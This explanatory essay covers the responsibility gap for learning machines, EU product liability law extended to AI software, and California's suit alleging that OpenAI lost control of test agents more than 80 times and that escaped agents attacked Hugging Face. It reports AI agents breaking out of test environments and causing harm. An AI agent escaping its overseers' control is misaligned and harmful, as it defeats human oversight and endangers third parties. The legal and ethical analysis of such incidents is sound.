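The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines could create a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody is responsible for what the machine does. We normally hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they knew how it would behave and could control it. Neither the makers nor the operator of a machine that keeps learning can fully predict what it will do, and the machine itself can't deserve blame.

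Suppose the hospital program that learned to favour patients who arrive by ambulance puts a man at the back of the queue because his wife drove him in, and he dies in the waiting room. No engineer wrote the rule that put him there, the nurse followed the screen as her managers had told her to, and punishing the program makes no sense. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007, and concluded that armies should not use them because somebody must be responsible for deaths in war. He can therefore accept that only people can bear responsibility and still deny that a person is always responsible.

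Critics have attacked the argument at different points. Sven Nyholm accepts that some robots have a kind of agency, but says they exercise it under human supervision. The supervisors can stop or change the robots, so they remain responsible, much as a manager does. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap, arguing that our ways of holding people responsible are more flexible than Matthias assumes. Peter Königs asks why a gap would be so bad, even if one existed.

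Matthias also seems to ask for too much knowledge. A maker may be unable to predict which failure will happen and still know that some failure is likely. Suppose that a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking out of its test environment, independently of the rest. Then:

chance of at least one breakout = 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Nobody could predict which agent would break out or how, but a company that ignored a 63 per cent chance could hardly claim it had no warning.

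That leaves cases where everybody took reasonable care and a machine did harm anyway. Matthias may be right that nobody deserves blame for these. But the injured person still has medical bills, and a court can make somebody pay them without blaming anyone.

### Liability without fault

Since 1985, European law has required a person injured by a defective product to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the old rules and extends this liability to software, including AI systems. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), someone who sells an app or an AI tool will be liable just as the maker of a kettle already is.

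The new rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December" in May. Earlier products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Member states must also pass their own laws to put the directive into effect, and Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent its bill to parliament.

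A product is defective under the directive if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can consider that a product keeps learning after its sale, but they don't have to decide whether it has goals, whose goals they are or whether it is an agent. If a robot lawnmower runs over someone's foot, the owner needs to show that a lawnmower should not do that. It makes no difference whether the mower was following a rule or pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. As long as makers control the software, they can also be liable for faulty updates and for failing to provide security updates, which removes much of the excuse that a product changed after it left the factory.

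The directive covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim for injury and damaged property, and consumers can also claim for lost data (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). But according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a firm that sells an AI agent under its own brand is not liable under these rules for money the agent loses, and JPMorgan leaves such losses to the customer. That is a large exception for software that people use to shop, pay bills and invest, because mistakes such as booking the wrong flight lose money without injuring anyone.

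The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022, then withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that members of the European Parliament are divided over whether to bring them back. One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house, which nobody would call innovative.

### California's suit against OpenAI

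The directive probably would not have helped Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim compensation under it and OpenAI was still testing the models behind the attack. California's suit relies instead on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a legal ground for stopping conduct that endangers the public. Both concern what OpenAI did and what it told people, so the court can decide the case without determining what OpenAI's agents wanted.

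California Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the agents "autonomous" throughout the complaint but places all the responsibility on OpenAI. The complaint dismisses the story of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous after removing or leaving out the safeguards it builds into its public models, and that it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. At a press conference, Bonta rejected the idea "that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, *The Wall Street Journal*).

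The complaint says both that the models "do not behave predictably" and that the attack was entirely foreseeable. These claims are compatible because a company can foresee a breakout without knowing which of its 1,000 agents will cause it. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Those incidents would be strong evidence that the company had been warned if most came before July, but later ones would show only that the problem continued, not that OpenAI should have expected the first attack.

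*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesman who called the incidents "misalignment" and said that the suit singled out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That may count in the company's favour if it shows that nobody knows how to prevent such incidents. But if every major lab has identified the danger, OpenAI could have planned for it before running the test.
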